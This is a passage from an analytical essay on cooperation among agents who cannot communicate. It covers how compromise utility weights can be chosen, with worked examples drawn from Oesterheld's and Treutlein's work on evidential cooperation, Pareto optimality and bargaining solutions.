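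This only helps if Alice's reasons for choosing a particular function are also reasons for Bob. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, another post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how an agent can get this wrong. People with popular goals might settle for a crude guess at what everyone wants, since it will include their own goals, and they might expect everyone else to do the same. But people with obscure goals don't share this reason for settling for a crude guess, so they may well follow a different rule. The post calls this mistake "superrationalizing". The agent thinks everyone would choose her rule, but she chose it because of her own circumstances.

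### Assumption A

Oesterheld places one condition, Assumption A, on the compromise function *u*∗. It is semi-strong Pareto, with *u*∗ in place of the group's preferences and with lotteries over what the agents might jointly do.

The assumption is hard to object to, because an agent who violated it would be willing to give up something to move everyone from one lottery to another that nobody prefers. Oesterheld adds that when an agent limits herself to functions that satisfy the assumption, correlated agents do the same, which benefits her.

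The argument's second, less obvious premise is that the compromise satisfies the vNM axioms. Oesterheld acknowledges that he assumes this by looking for a utility function rather than a more general kind of compromise preference. Harsanyi's theorem then applies, so *u*∗ must be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities with non-negative weights.

Alice and Bob could accept both premises and still behave selfishly, because each one's own utility function satisfies Assumption A. Alice's, for example, is a weighted sum in which Bob's weight is zero. To show that they should cooperate, we also need a reason for them to use the same weights, and for those weights to be positive.

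### When each agent can act on her own

Even agents who share a compromise function may not know what to do, because the best action for one can depend on what the others are doing. Oesterheld avoids this problem by assuming that utilities are additively separable. If *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ are the agents' choices, this means that agent *i*'s utility has the form

*u*ᵢ(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ) = *u*ᵢ₁(*c*₁) + *u*ᵢ₂(*c*₂) + … + *u*ᵢₙ(*c*ₙ),

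where *u*ᵢⱼ(*c*ⱼ) is the contribution that agent *j*'s choice makes to agent *i*'s utility. On Earth this would be a severe restriction, since the effects of one person's actions constantly depend on what other people do. It is more natural for agents who are too far apart to interact.

Oesterheld proves that if every agent's utility is separable, so is any compromise function that satisfies Assumption A. We only have to rearrange the weighted sum. If the weights are *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, we can collect all the terms that involve agent *j*'s choice, which are

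*w*₁*u*₁ⱼ(*c*ⱼ) + *w*₂*u*₂ⱼ(*c*ⱼ) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙⱼ(*c*ⱼ).

No other agent's choice appears here. Agent *j* can therefore do her part by maximizing this expression, without knowing what anyone else is doing.

Some familiar values are not separable. A total utilitarian can add up the welfare in each part of the universe, but an average utilitarian cannot evaluate one part in isolation. Creating a billion people with a welfare of 5 raises the average if everyone else has a welfare of 4 and lowers it if everyone else has a welfare of 6. The same problem arises for someone who wants at least one proof of a certain theorem to exist somewhere, since a second proof adds nothing. Oesterheld thinks biodiversity may be another case, and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* adds any good with diminishing returns across the whole multiverse.

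The size of the universe makes this less of a problem for some of these values. One agent can barely change the average welfare of a vast universe, so she could treat it as fixed and ask whether the people she creates would be above or below it. But agents who reason alike may change it together, so she still has to estimate what all of them will do.

In other cases, knowing the compromise function hardly helps. In Oesterheld's "Platonia five", adapted from a puzzle of Hofstadter's, a trillionaire writes to twenty people who cannot communicate. If exactly five reply, each of those five gets a billion dollars, and otherwise nobody gets anything. The sum of the players' winnings is an obvious compromise function, but it is maximized when exactly five people reply, which the players already knew to aim for. Their best option is for each to reply with probability 1/4. There is then about a 20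 percent chance that exactly five reply, and each player has about a 5 percent chance of winning. If the letters were numbered from 1 to 20, the players could do much better by settling on the same five numbers before looking at their own.

### Common weights

Oesterheld argues that agents should not give extra weight to their own goals. Suppose that two agents in symmetric positions will each choose between taking *x* units of utility and giving the other slightly more, *x* + ε. Both do better if both give. But if each counts her own utility double, both will take whenever ε is smaller than *x*. He argues that agents who maximize different functions could gain by trading again, until they all maximize the same one. He was only moderately confident that every biased compromise forgoes gains in this way, and he had no formal proof.

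In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Johannes Treutlein proves a version of the claim for separable utilities. Each option an agent has corresponds to a list of the utilities it produces for everyone. These lists form her feasible set, which is convex if she can randomize. The joint feasible set contains every total of one list from each agent. If each agent picks the list that maximizes a weighted sum of its utilities, and all agents use the same positive weights, the total is Pareto optimal. If the feasible sets have smooth boundaries and two agents use weights that differ even after rescaling, the total is not Pareto optimal.

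The first half follows because each agent maximizes her contribution to the common weighted sum, so no joint plan gives a larger sum. Because every weight is positive, a plan that benefited someone and harmed nobody would give a larger sum, so no such plan exists.

For the second half, suppose the total is Pareto optimal. Because the joint feasible set is convex, the total must maximize some weighted sum, as the last part of this section explains. Each agent's contribution must maximize that same sum over her own set, since otherwise she could increase the sum by switching to another contribution. But a point on a smooth boundary can maximize only one weighted sum, up to scale, so every agent must have been using the same weights.

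Suppose that each of two agents can produce *x* units of utility for agent 1 and *y* units for agent 2, as long as *x*² + *y*² is at most 1. The table gives the results for three sets of weights.

| Weight on own utility : weight on the other's | Agent 1 produces | Agent 2 produces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 : 1 | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.89) | (1.34, 1.34) |
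| 1 : 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 1.41) |

With a 2:1 bias, agent 1 stops at a point where giving up another 0.01 of her own utility would produce about 0.02 for agent 2. Agent 2 is in the same position, so if both gave up another 0.01, each would gain about 0.01 on net. Treutlein's theorem guarantees that such unused gains exist. They are small in this example because the first steps away from selfishness require very little sacrifice. A selfish agent can produce 0.1 for the other by giving up 0.005 of her own utility, so the biased agents still get about 82 percent of the gain from full cooperation.

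Without the smoothness condition, a bias can cause no loss. Suppose that each agent can produce (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.8) or any lottery over these. Then (0.8, 0.8) is the best choice for anyone whose bias is less than 4:1, so two agents with a 2:1 bias choose the same option as two impartial agents. Treutlein notes that agents can disagree slightly about the weights at a kink like this and still reach a Pareto-optimal total.

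Flat stretches of the frontier cause the opposite problem, because agents can agree on the weights and still not know what to do. In one of Treutlein's examples, two agents can each produce any pair of utilities that adds up to 1, and both get 0 without a compromise. If the weights are equal, all these pairs are equally good. Agent 1 might produce (2, −1) while agent 2 produces (0.5, 0.5), for a total of (2.5, −0.5). This is Pareto optimal, but agent 2 would be better off without a compromise. Treutlein proves that this cannot happen if the joint feasible set is strictly convex, and he expects it to be rare in practice, since several agents' frontiers would need flat stretches with exactly the same slope. But linear tastes, like those of the cake eaters, can easily produce such frontiers.

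Common weights can be unfair. If both agents in the table gave agent 1 twice as much weight as agent 2, each would produce (0.89, 0.45), for a total of (1.79, 0.89). This is Pareto optimal, but agent 2 gets less than the 1 she would get if both were selfish. She would do better if each agent gave her own utility twice as much weight as the other's, although that compromise is not Pareto optimal. Treutlein's theorem gives the parties a reason to agree on weights, but they still need to find weights that each would accept.

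### Weights when correlation is imperfect

The table assumes that everyone follows the same rule, but an agent may have much better evidence about some agents than about others. Finnveden considers a universe with a huge number of agents who want paperclips and a huge number who want staples. If a paperclip agent follows a cooperative rule, she becomes 20 percentage points more confident that any given other paperclip agent follows it, but only 10 points more confident that any given staple agent does. The same holds for the staple agents, with the roles reversed.

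Paperclip agents who cooperate leave each other with fewer paperclips, so an agent has to weigh the additional cooperation she can expect from her own side against that from the other. Paperclip agents can make six staples for every paperclip they give up, while staple agents can make only one paperclip for every staple. Under Finnveden's formula, a mutually beneficial deal exists if the product of these two rates, 6, is greater than the product of the two ratios of correlations, (20/10) × (20/10) = 4. A deal is therefore possible here, but it would not be if paperclip agents could make only three staples per paperclip.

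We apply the same correlations to the circle example, with two equally large groups in place of the two agents. Suppose that everyone who follows the rule produces *x* for her own group's goals and *y* for the other's, while everyone else produces 1 and 0. Following the rule changes an agent's expected utility in proportion to 0.2(*x* − 1) + 0.1*y*. The first term is what her own group gives up, and the second is what the other group contributes. The sum is largest when *x* is twice *y*, as an agent with a 2:1 bias would choose. It is about 0.024 under this biased rule and 0.012 under the impartial rule.

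This is consistent with Treutlein's theorem, since both groups would still do better with equal weights if everyone complied. But an agent who uses evidential decision theory cares about how much compliance her own choice leads her to expect. Beyond the 2:1 point, each further sacrifice leads her to expect greater losses from her own side than gains from the other. Oesterheld's case for impartial weights therefore depends on agents being about as correlated with those who have other values as with those who share their own. He acknowledges that many of his arguments assume perfect correlation. If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate much more with those who share their values, the best rule in this example could be close to selfishness.

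### Weights without a group preference

A weighted sum can also be derived without Harsanyi's theorem. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) starts from the standard result that if the feasible set is closed and convex, every Pareto-optimal point in it maximizes some weighted sum of utilities with non-negative weights. This result doesn't require the group to have any preferences. With two agents, we can draw a line that touches the set at the Pareto-optimal point and has the whole set on one side, and the slope of the line gives the weights. With more agents, a supporting hyperplane replaces the line. In the circle example, the joint feasible set is a disc of radius 2. The line that touches it at (1.41, 1.41) corresponds to equal weights, and the line at (1.79, 0.89) to weights of 2 and 1.

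The converse fails when some weights are zero. Suppose that two agents can get any utilities up to 1 each. If agent 2 has no weight, then (1, 0) maximizes the weighted sum, but (1, 1) is better for agent 2 and no worse for agent 1. If all the weights are positive, every point that maximizes the sum is Pareto optimal, but some Pareto-optimal points don't maximize any such sum. For instance, the Pareto-optimal point (2, 0) in the disc maximizes a weighted sum only if agent 2's weight is zero. Che and colleagues show that a point is Pareto optimal exactly when it can be found by maximizing in several rounds. Each round maximizes a new weighted sum among the points that tied for best in the previous round, and the last round uses only positive weights.

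Assuming convexity is restrictive when agents cannot communicate. Suppose two agents get (3, 0) if both choose plan A, (0, 3) if both choose plan B, (1, 1) if both choose plan C, and (0, 0) if they choose different plans. If they could watch the same coin toss, they could pick A or B at random and expect (1.5, 1.5), which both prefer to C. If they toss separate coins, their choices differ half of the time and they can expect only (0.75, 0.75). Without a shared coin, C is Pareto optimal, but it doesn't maximize any weighted sum, because A or B always has a higher one. Treutlein treats the joint feasible set as convex in general, but when agents randomize independently, this is guaranteed only if their utilities are separable. The joint set is then the sum of the agents' own sets, which are convex, and sums of convex sets are convex. Separability therefore supports using a weighted sum as well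 as allowing each agent to act alone.

The weights obtained this way belong to a particular point in a particular feasible set. Suppose that both agents in the circle example become twice as good at producing utility for agent 1, so that selfish behaviour now gives a total of (2, 1). If they always split the gain over selfish behaviour equally, measured in the given units, they choose (1.41, 1.41) in the original situation and (2.54, 1.54) in the new one. Both points are Pareto optimal, so each maximizes a weighted sum. But the weights are equal in the original situation, while agent 2's weight is about 2.4 times agent 1's in the new one, so no single weighted sum leads to both choices. Harsanyi's group cannot change its weights like this. If it starts with equal weights, it has to choose (3.58, 0.89) in the new situation, which is worse for agent 2 than selfish behaviour.

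The agents still have a reason to keep the weights fixed that doesn't depend on a group's preferences. If they choose a rule before learning which of two equally likely situations they are in, splitting the gains equally in each gives them expected utilities of (1.98, 1.48). If agent 2's weight is instead 1.7 times agent 1's in both situations, they get (1.01, 1.72) in the original one and (3.05, 1.30) in the new one. The average is (2.03, 1.51), which is better for both, and neither does worse in either situation than under selfish behaviour. This is Treutlein's theorem again, with situations in place of agents. Expected utility is a sum of contributions from different situations, so using different weights in each wastes some of the gains. The argument is weaker for agents who already know which situation they are in, and it assumes that the agents agree on the probabilities.

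Finnveden suggests that agents could do without a compromise function. Each would try to approximate a procedure that searches for a joint policy, then do her part of that policy. The policy should serve each participant's values better than if she had pursued only those values. It should also be Pareto optimal, divide the gains fairly and be easy to converge on. Nobody who follows this procedure has to choose weights or assume that the group has preferences. But if the feasible set is convex and everyone evaluates the policy with the same probabilities, the policy will still maximize some weighted sum of the participants' utilities.

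Oesterheld's proposal can therefore reach a weighted sum without Harsanyi's theorem. If utilities are separable and the parties want a Pareto-optimal result, there are weights that all of them can use, even though no group exists whose preferences could satisfy the vNM axioms. Harsanyi's theorem is more useful to an individual agent who has already decided to adopt some utility function as a compromise, because it shows that the function must be a weighted sum if it respects unanimity. The theorem doesn't give her a reason to think that anyone else will use her weights.

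The two approaches also differ in what agents have to know. To derive the weights from a Pareto-optimal point, agents first have to find that point, so they need to know what all the parties want and what each can do. An agent who starts with a compromise utility function can act on what she knows about her own surroundings and the other parties' goals, but she has to choose the weights before she knows what outcome they will lead to.

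## Linear values: why a weighted sum gives everything to a few parties

Choosing the weights in advance is risky when the parties' utilities are linear in resources, because a small change in the weights can move everything from one party to another. Linear means that each further unit of a resource is worth as much to a party as the one before. A party's weighted return is this constant value multiplied by the party's weight. The weighted sum is highest when every unit goes to the party with the highest weighted return, and because returns never fall, it never becomes better to switch to another party. If two parties value a resource equally and their weights are 51 and 49, the party with 51 gets all of it, which economists call a corner solution.

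### Specialization

Corner solutions can be very productive. Suppose one agent cares only about art and another only about forests. With all her resources, the art lover can produce 10 units of art, 20 units of forest or any mixture in between. The forest lover can produce 8 units of art, or 4 of forest. If each serves her own values, they get 10 units of art and 4 of forest. If both maximize the equally weighted sum of their values, the art lover produces only forest and the forest lover only art, for a total of 8 units of art and 20 of forest.

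The art lover is better at producing both goods. She gives up half a unit of art for each unit of forest she produces, while the forest lover gives up two. The art lover therefore has a comparative advantage in forests. Oesterheld expects much of the gain from cooperation to come from comparative advantages like this one.

In this case, however, the art lover ends up with 8 units of art instead of 10. Other weights don't solve the problem. If art has more than twice the weight of forests, both agents produce only art, for a total of 18 units of art and 0 of forest. If it has less than half the weight, both produce only forests, for 0 of art and 24 of forest. Any weight in between leads to 8 of art and 20 of forest. Both can gain only if art has exactly twice the weight of forests, because the art lover is then indifferent between her two options. She could spend 30 percent of her resources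 on art, for a total of 11 of art and 14 of forest, but the weights give her no reason to choose that share over any other.

### Three players and two flavours

The two cake eaters who had trouble with their utility scales come from a three-player game that Oesterheld calls "superrational cake cutting". The players can send one another any amount of cake but can't communicate. We can call them Vera, Stan, and Nell. Vera prefers vanilla, Stan prefers strawberry, and Nell likes both equally.

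| Player | Utility per vanilla cake | Utility per strawberry cake | Starts with | Utility of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 2 | 1 | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry | 3 |
| Stan | 1 | 4 | 3 vanilla | 3 |
| Nell | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry | 1 |

Oesterheld mentions one division that is better for everyone. Vera gets two vanilla cakes and a strawberry cake, Stan gets a strawberry cake, and Nell gets two vanilla cakes. Their utilities, in that order, are (5, 4, 2). This is still not Pareto optimal, because if Vera trades her strawberry cake for one of Nell's vanilla cakes, the utilities become (6, 4, 2), which is better for Vera and no worse for the others.

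*Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) gives a simple test for such improvements. It orders the players by how strongly they prefer one good to the other, here Vera, Nell, Stan. In an efficient division, nobody who eats strawberry is ahead of someone else who eats vanilla, so at most one player eats both. Oesterheld's division fails this test because Vera eats strawberry while Nell, behind her, eats vanilla. After the swap, only Nell eats both.

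The next table shows what happens when the players maximize a weighted sum.

| Weights (Vera : Stan : Nell) | Vanilla goes to | Strawberry goes to | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | Vera | Stan | (8, 8, 0) |
| 1 : 1 : 3 | Nell | Stan | (0, 8, 4) |
| 3 : 1 : 5 | Vera | Nell | (8, 0, 2) |
| 1 : 1 : 5 | Nell | Nell | (0, 0, 6) |
| 5 : 1 : 1 | Vera | Vera | (10, 0, 0) |
| 1 : 3 : 1 | Stan | Stan | (0, 12, 0) |

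Any other weights give either one of these six results or an exact tie. With two flavours and no ties, at most two players get cake, so someone always gets none and would have done better to keep her own. Equal weights more than double total utility, from 7 to 16, but Nell gives up her strawberry cake and gets nothing.

All three players can gain only if Nell's weight is exactly twice Vera's or exactly four times Stan's. Weights of 2 for Vera, 1 for Stan and 4 for Nell satisfy both conditions. A vanilla cake then has a weighted return of 4 with Vera, 1 with Stan and 4 with Nell, and a strawberry cake has 2, 4 and 4. The division with utilities (6, 4, 2) has a weighted sum of 24, the highest possible. Giving all six cakes to Nell also yields 24, as does giving all the vanilla to Vera and all the strawberry to Stan. Of all the ways to split the two flavours between the tied players, only about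 a third leave everyone better off than keeping their own cake.

*Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi, 2019) shows that when utilities are linear, a division is Pareto optimal if and only if there are positive weights for which each object goes only to the agents with the highest weighted value for it. Two agents can therefore share an object only if their weighted values for it are equal.

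Parties with linear values can avoid this problem if some use of resources benefits all of them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a million people who each value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as "consensium", a good that everyone values. Acting alone, each would spend everything on her own simulations. If they agree to produce only consensium, each gets a million times as much of it as she could have made alone, and is a thousand times better off. A weighted sum also favors producing only consensium unless someone has more than a thousandth of the total weight, because resources spent on one person's simulations count a thousand times her weight, while resources spent on consensium count everyone's weight once.

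### Acting separately at a tie

A planner facing a tie could pick any of the best divisions, but agents who can't communicate have to pick separately, and this can go wrong even if they all have the same division in mind. Suppose the cake players aim for (6, 4, 2), which requires one strawberry cake for Stan and one for Nell. Vera and Nell hold one each. Vera might send hers to Nell, expecting Nell to supply Stan, while Nell keeps her own, expecting Vera to supply him. Stan, who has sent away his three vanilla cakes, then gets nothing in return. The result is (6, 0, 3), which also has a weighted sum of 24.

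The same thing goes wrong in Treutlein's example from the previous section, where two agents can each produce any pair of utilities that adds up to 1. The obvious compromise is a total of (1, 1). The agents can reach it if agent 1 contributes (2, −1) and agent 2 contributes (−1, 2), or if both contribute (0.5, 0.5). But if agent 1 follows the first plan and agent 2 follows the second, the total is (2.5, −0.5).

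This mismatch harms agent 2 but wastes nothing, since the total is still Pareto optimal. In other settings, ties can also cause waste. *Market tallies* (2026) describes a market with three potential buyers and two sellers, each with one item. A public tally shows that two of the buyers value the items highly. Each buyer knows whether she is one of them, but not which of the others is. Any rule that assigns each buyer to a seller in advance must send two of the three to the same seller. If those two are the ones who value the items highly, one of them goes without and one item stays unsold.

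Such ties require the flat stretches of different agents' frontiers to have exactly the same slope. Treutlein therefore expects them to be rare, but the slopes do match when agents hold the same kind of resource. For example, a vanilla cake is worth twice as much to Vera as to Nell whether Vera or Stan sends it.

Tied weights are also no coincidence if the parties choose them to give everyone something. Ties arise at market prices too. *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?* (Hsu, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2015) studies prices at which every buyer can get a bundle she likes best. The lowest such prices always leave some buyers indifferent between bundles. In one example, every buyer values the same popular good, and all but one of them value another good just as much, a different one for each buyer. Everyone can be satisfied, but if the indifferent buyers toss coins, about half of them will try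 to buy the popular good. If the buyers' valuations don't line up exactly, demand for any good can exceed supply by at most one.

A simple rule for ties is to split them equally. Treutlein suggests that agents in his example could settle on (0.5, 0.5) because it is the symmetric choice. The cake players can use the same rule with the weights 2 : 1 : 4, so nobody has to guess what anyone else is sending. Everyone who holds vanilla sends half of it to Vera and half to Nell, and everyone who holds strawberry sends half to Stan and half to Nell. The result is (4, 4, 3), which is better for all three than keeping their own cake.

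Small differences in effort or expense can also help. Oesterheld notes that when someone asks for a window to be opened, the person sitting closest usually does it, even though the walk would be little trouble for anyone else. If sending cake cost a tiny amount of postage, Nell would keep her strawberry cake and Vera her vanilla cake. The only way to reach (6, 4, 2) would then be for Vera to send her strawberry cake to Stan, and for Stan to send two vanilla cakes to Vera and one to Nell.

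Neither remedy protects against small errors in the weights. If the players give Nell a weight of 3.99 instead of 4, there are no ties to split and she gets nothing, while at 4.01 she gets all six cakes.

### Diminishing returns

Small errors matter much less if the first units of a resource are worth more to each party than later ones. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) gives the example of deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. The ecologists may care more about large animals and the diversity of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could then remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and the ecologists might still get 60 percent of what they want. Both sides would prefer this to an even chance of complete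 victory.

Suppose that two parties share one unit of a resource and that a share *r* gives a party a utility of *r*ᵃ, where *a* is between 0 and 1. The weighted sum is highest when the ratio of their shares equals the ratio of their weights raised to the power 1/(1 − *a*). As *a* approaches 1, this power grows without limit, and so does the advantage of the party with the larger weight. The table shows the results for weights of 51 and 49, including the case of logarithmic utility.

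| Utility of a share *r* | Share for the party with weight 51 |
|---|---|
| log *r* | 51% |
| square root of *r* | 52% |
| *r* to the power 0.9 | 60% |
| *r* to the power 0.99 | 98% |
| *r* | 100% |

The circle example from the previous section is the square-root case, since the squares of the two utilities add up to 1. Its frontier has no flat stretches, so a small change in the weights changes the outcome only slightly.

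Diminishing returns also remove ties when they make the joint feasible set strictly convex, meaning that the midpoint between any two of its points lies strictly inside it. If two different totals had the same highest weighted sum, their midpoint would have that sum too. But a point inside the set can't have the highest sum, because some nearby point has a higher one. So only one total can be best, and Treutlein proves that only one contribution from each agent can produce it. The condition is stricter than necessary. It fails for the art lover and the forest lover, but if they agreed on the total of 11 and 14, each would still know what to contribute.

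A weighted sum can divide resources between two parties even if only one of them has diminishing returns. In another of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total amount the two of them spend on her values. Each of them adds √(2*x*) to Bob's utility by spending *x* on his values. Without a compromise, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If Bob's weight is λ times Alice's, each of them should spend λ²/2 on his values, as long as they have that much, and the rest on hers. In the compromise Treutlein calculates, this amount is about 1.85, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.85. But if we add a third party with linear values like Alice's, everything that isn't spent on Bob's values goes to whichever of the two linear parties has the higher weight.

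Bob's returns diminish separately in each place. If they diminished only with the total amount of some good in the universe, an agent who took the rest of the universe as given would again face a practically linear problem, because each unit she added would be worth almost the same as the last.

Some agents may even have increasing returns. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half the available matter would give her only a quarter of the value, so she would rather take a 50% chance of getting all of it. With two such agents, maximizing a weighted sum gives everything to one of them. If they tie, splitting the matter equally would halve the total value. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

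### Many different opportunities

Parties with linear values can still get a smooth compromise if their opportunities differ enough. Oesterheld suspects that the main condition for finding weights that benefit everyone equally is that each party's expected utility changes continuously with the weights. He notes that the cake game violates this condition when players already know how much cake each of them owns, but it would also do so if they didn't know. As long as their tastes are fixed, any given weights send all the vanilla to the same player, whoever owned it at the start, unless there is a tie. For the compromise to be smooth, the relative value of resources to different parties has to vary.

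Suppose two parties with linear values each control half of a huge number of worlds. Each world has one unit of a resource, which is worth *x* to party 1 and 1 − *x* to party 2. The value of *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across worlds and doesn't depend on who controls them. If both parties are selfish, each gets an average of 0.25 per world. If they instead maximize the equally weighted sum of their values, each world's resource goes to whoever values it more, and each party gets an average of 0.375.

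With weights of 51 and 49, party 1 gets the resource wherever *x* is above 0.49. The parties then average about 0.380 and 0.370, so the small difference in weights hardly matters. If *x* were 0.5 in every world, the same weights would give party 1 an average of 0.5 and party 2 nothing. When *x* varies across worlds, both parties do better than under selfishness as long as party 1 has between about 29 and 71 percent of the total weight.

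Each agent still gives her whole resource to one party, and exact ties almost never occur. The frontier is curved because, as a party's weight increases, it first gains the worlds where its advantage is largest, then those where its advantage is smaller. Across many worlds, this has the same effect as diminishing returns, although nobody's values have changed.

A larger variety of goods also makes the remaining ties less important. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi report that when *n* agents divide goods that all of them value, any Pareto-optimal utilities can be reached with at most *n* − 1 sharings, where a good divided between two agents counts as one sharing and a good divided among three counts as two. The three cake players need at most two. In the division (6, 4, 2), they need both, so they share every flavour. With a hundred flavours, at least 98 could each go entirely to one player,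 and a mistake about the other two would usually matter little. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi also cite a 2014 result by John Dickerson and colleagues that if goods have random values, there are enough of them, and each goes to the agent who values it most, then very likely nobody will prefer someone else's bundle to her own.

Agents who choose weights in advance have to estimate how much *x* varies. If it varied only between 0.49 and 0.51, weights of 51 and 49 would again give party 1 the resource in practically every world.

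## Which weights each party would accept: participation constraints and disagreement points

Even a party who knew exactly what a set of weights would lead to would need a reason to accept it, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't give one. Its premises cover how the members and the group rank lotteries, but not what each member would have without the group. A group can therefore satisfy all the premises, including strong Pareto, while some members are worse off than they would be outside it. This may not matter to a planner who sets policy for people who can't leave, but it matters for a compromise among distant agents, because nobody can force them to join.

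A participation constraint requires that each party expect at least as much utility from the compromise as she would get without it. The disagreement point is the list of utilities *d*ᵢ that each party *i* would get without the compromise. We can call a set of weights admissible if at least one outcome that maximizes the weighted sum gives every party *i* at least *d*ᵢ. In the circle example, two selfish agents get (1, 1), while two agents who maximize the same weighted sum reach a point on a circle of radius 2. Both then get at least 1 as long as neither weight is more than about 1.73 times the other. Weights of 2 and 1 are outside this range, which is why they left agent 2 worse off than when both agents were selfish.

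Admissible weights always exist if the feasible set is closed, bounded and convex and contains the disagreement point. Some Pareto-optimal outcome is then at least as good as the disagreement point for everyone, and every Pareto-optimal outcome maximizes some weighted sum. But weights count as admissible if even one of the outcomes that maximize the sum is acceptable, so when several outcomes tie, the parties may end up at an unacceptable one. The art lover and the forest lover can gain together only at such a tie, and the same is true of the three cake players.

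If the feasible set is not convex, there may be no admissible weights. In the earlier example, two agents with no shared coin to flip get (3, 0) from plan A, (0, 3) from plan B and (1, 1) from plan C. If both would choose C anyway, every weighted sum ranks A or B above C, and switching would leave one agent with 0 instead of 1.

Alice and Bob, from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, are easier to satisfy. Alice has 10 units of a resource and linear returns, while Bob has 5 units and diminishing returns. If each acts selfishly, she gets 10 and he gets about 3.16. If Bob's weight is λ times Alice's, she gets 15 − λ² and he gets 2λ, so neither loses by cooperating if λ is between about 1.58 and 2.24. Bob would reject equal weights, because he would get only 2 while Alice got 14.

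### Putting utilities on one scale

An obvious way to choose weights is to put all utility functions on a common scale and add them up. Range normalization does this by giving each party's worst possible outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Oesterheld objects that this can leave a party worse off than they would be without a compromise. If a millionaire and a beggar with different preferences are given equal weight, the millionaire devotes half her resources to the beggar's wishes and gets little in return.

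The problem can also arise between agents with equal resources. Suppose one agent cares mostly about a state of the world that is hardly ever attainable. Another only distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, and most choices affect which she gets. An ordinary choice might then change the first agent's normalized utility by 0.01 and the second's by 0.5. Maximizing the sum will nearly always favour the second agent, so the first may have no reason to take part.

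When agents cannot communicate, this problem goes beyond fairness. An agent who adopts range normalization because it benefits her is superrationalizing, since the agents it harms don't share her reason. She might hope they will compromise in some other way that still helps her, but Oesterheld replies that her using such tricks to exclude others is evidence that others are excluding her.

Variance normalization rescales utility functions so that they all have the same variance across some set of outcomes. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defended it in 2020 by showing that, under strong assumptions of ignorance, it gives everyone the same voting power, meaning that each person is equally likely to change which option comes out best. Oesterheld had called this line of work promising, but Treutlein gives a small game in which variance normalization fails.

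Player 1 can stand firm, which leaves her own utility unchanged and lowers player 2's by 3 units, or give way, which lowers her own by 1 and leaves player 2's unchanged. Player 2 can act normally, which gives her 3 units, or do something worse for both, which gives her 2 and lowers player 1's utility by 3. The total utilities are as follows.

| | Player 2 acts normally | Player 2 does the worse thing |
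|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stands firm | (0, 0) | (−3, −1) |
| Player 1 gives way | (−1, 3) | (−4, 2) |

Without a compromise, player 1 stands firm, player 2 acts normally, and both get 0. If all four outcomes count as equally likely, the two utility functions have the same variance, so normalizing them gives them equal weights. Their sum is highest when player 1 gives way, which leaves her with −1 instead of the 0 she gets without a compromise.

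The game is an odd test because it offers no mutual gain. Player 1 already has 0, the most she can get. Treutlein's own bargaining model excludes such games by assuming that all parties can gain at once. Some weights also avoid the loss. Giving way lowers player 1's payoff by one unit and raises player 2's by three, so if player 1's weight is at least three times player 2's, standing firm maximizes the weighted sum and the players do what they would have done anyway.

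Alice and Bob provide a better test, since both can gain. Suppose every division of Alice's 10 units is treated as equally likely, and likewise for Bob's 5. The variance of Alice's utility is then 6.25 times that of Bob's. To equalize the variances, we multiply Bob's utility by the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5. This is above the upper limit of 2.24, so Alice gets 8.75 instead of the 10 she could have had by herself. The objection to variance normalization therefore holds even when there are gains to share, although a different distribution over outcomes would have produced different weights. A small correction is enough here, since raising Alice's weight by 12 percent gives her back her 10 units.

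### Equal gains

Oesterheld proposes building the participation constraint into the choice of weights. His Assumption B requires every party to have the same expected gain from adopting the compromise function. If that gain is positive, no party has a reason to stay out. For Alice and Bob, in the units given, the assumption yields a λ of about 2.03, and each gains 0.89.

He considers the assumption underspecified, partly because it is unclear what the compromise should be compared with. The simplest comparison is with a world in which nobody compromises. An agent might instead compare what she expects from cooperating with what she expects from defecting, using whatever decision theory she accepts. Or she might compare the full compromise with one that all the others carry out without her, leaving her utility function out of the sum. This last comparison measures what her participation adds,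 much as social choice theorists measure a voter's power.

Another difficulty is that some value systems have more adherents or more resources than others. Suppose an agent knows that someone else with exactly her goals has already joined. The compromise will serve those goals even if she stays out, so she may gain nothing by joining. Oesterheld suggests making gains proportional to the resources that each value system contributes. He mentions as a possible model the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint product according to what each participant adds to the groups she could join.

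"The same gain" also requires a common unit, so Assumption B brings back the interpersonal comparisons it was supposed to replace. Oesterheld replies that mistakes about the unit do less harm here than in a plain sum, and the example supports him. Suppose we multiply Bob's utility function by ten, so that a gain of 0.1 in the old units counts as 1. Equal gains now require a λ of about 1.69 in the old units. Alice gains 2.15 and Bob gains 0.21 in the old units, much less than before, but both still do better than without a compromise. In a plain sum, the same change makes each of them spend as much as possible on Bob, up to 50 units, and leaves Alice with nothing.

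### The weights implied by the Nash bargaining solution

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that doesn't need a common unit. The parties choose the feasible outcome *x* that maximizes the product of their gains, (*x*₁ − *d*₁)(*x*₂ − *d*₂)…(*x*ₙ − *d*ₙ). If we multiply Bob's utility function by ten, every product becomes ten times as large, so the same outcome is still best.

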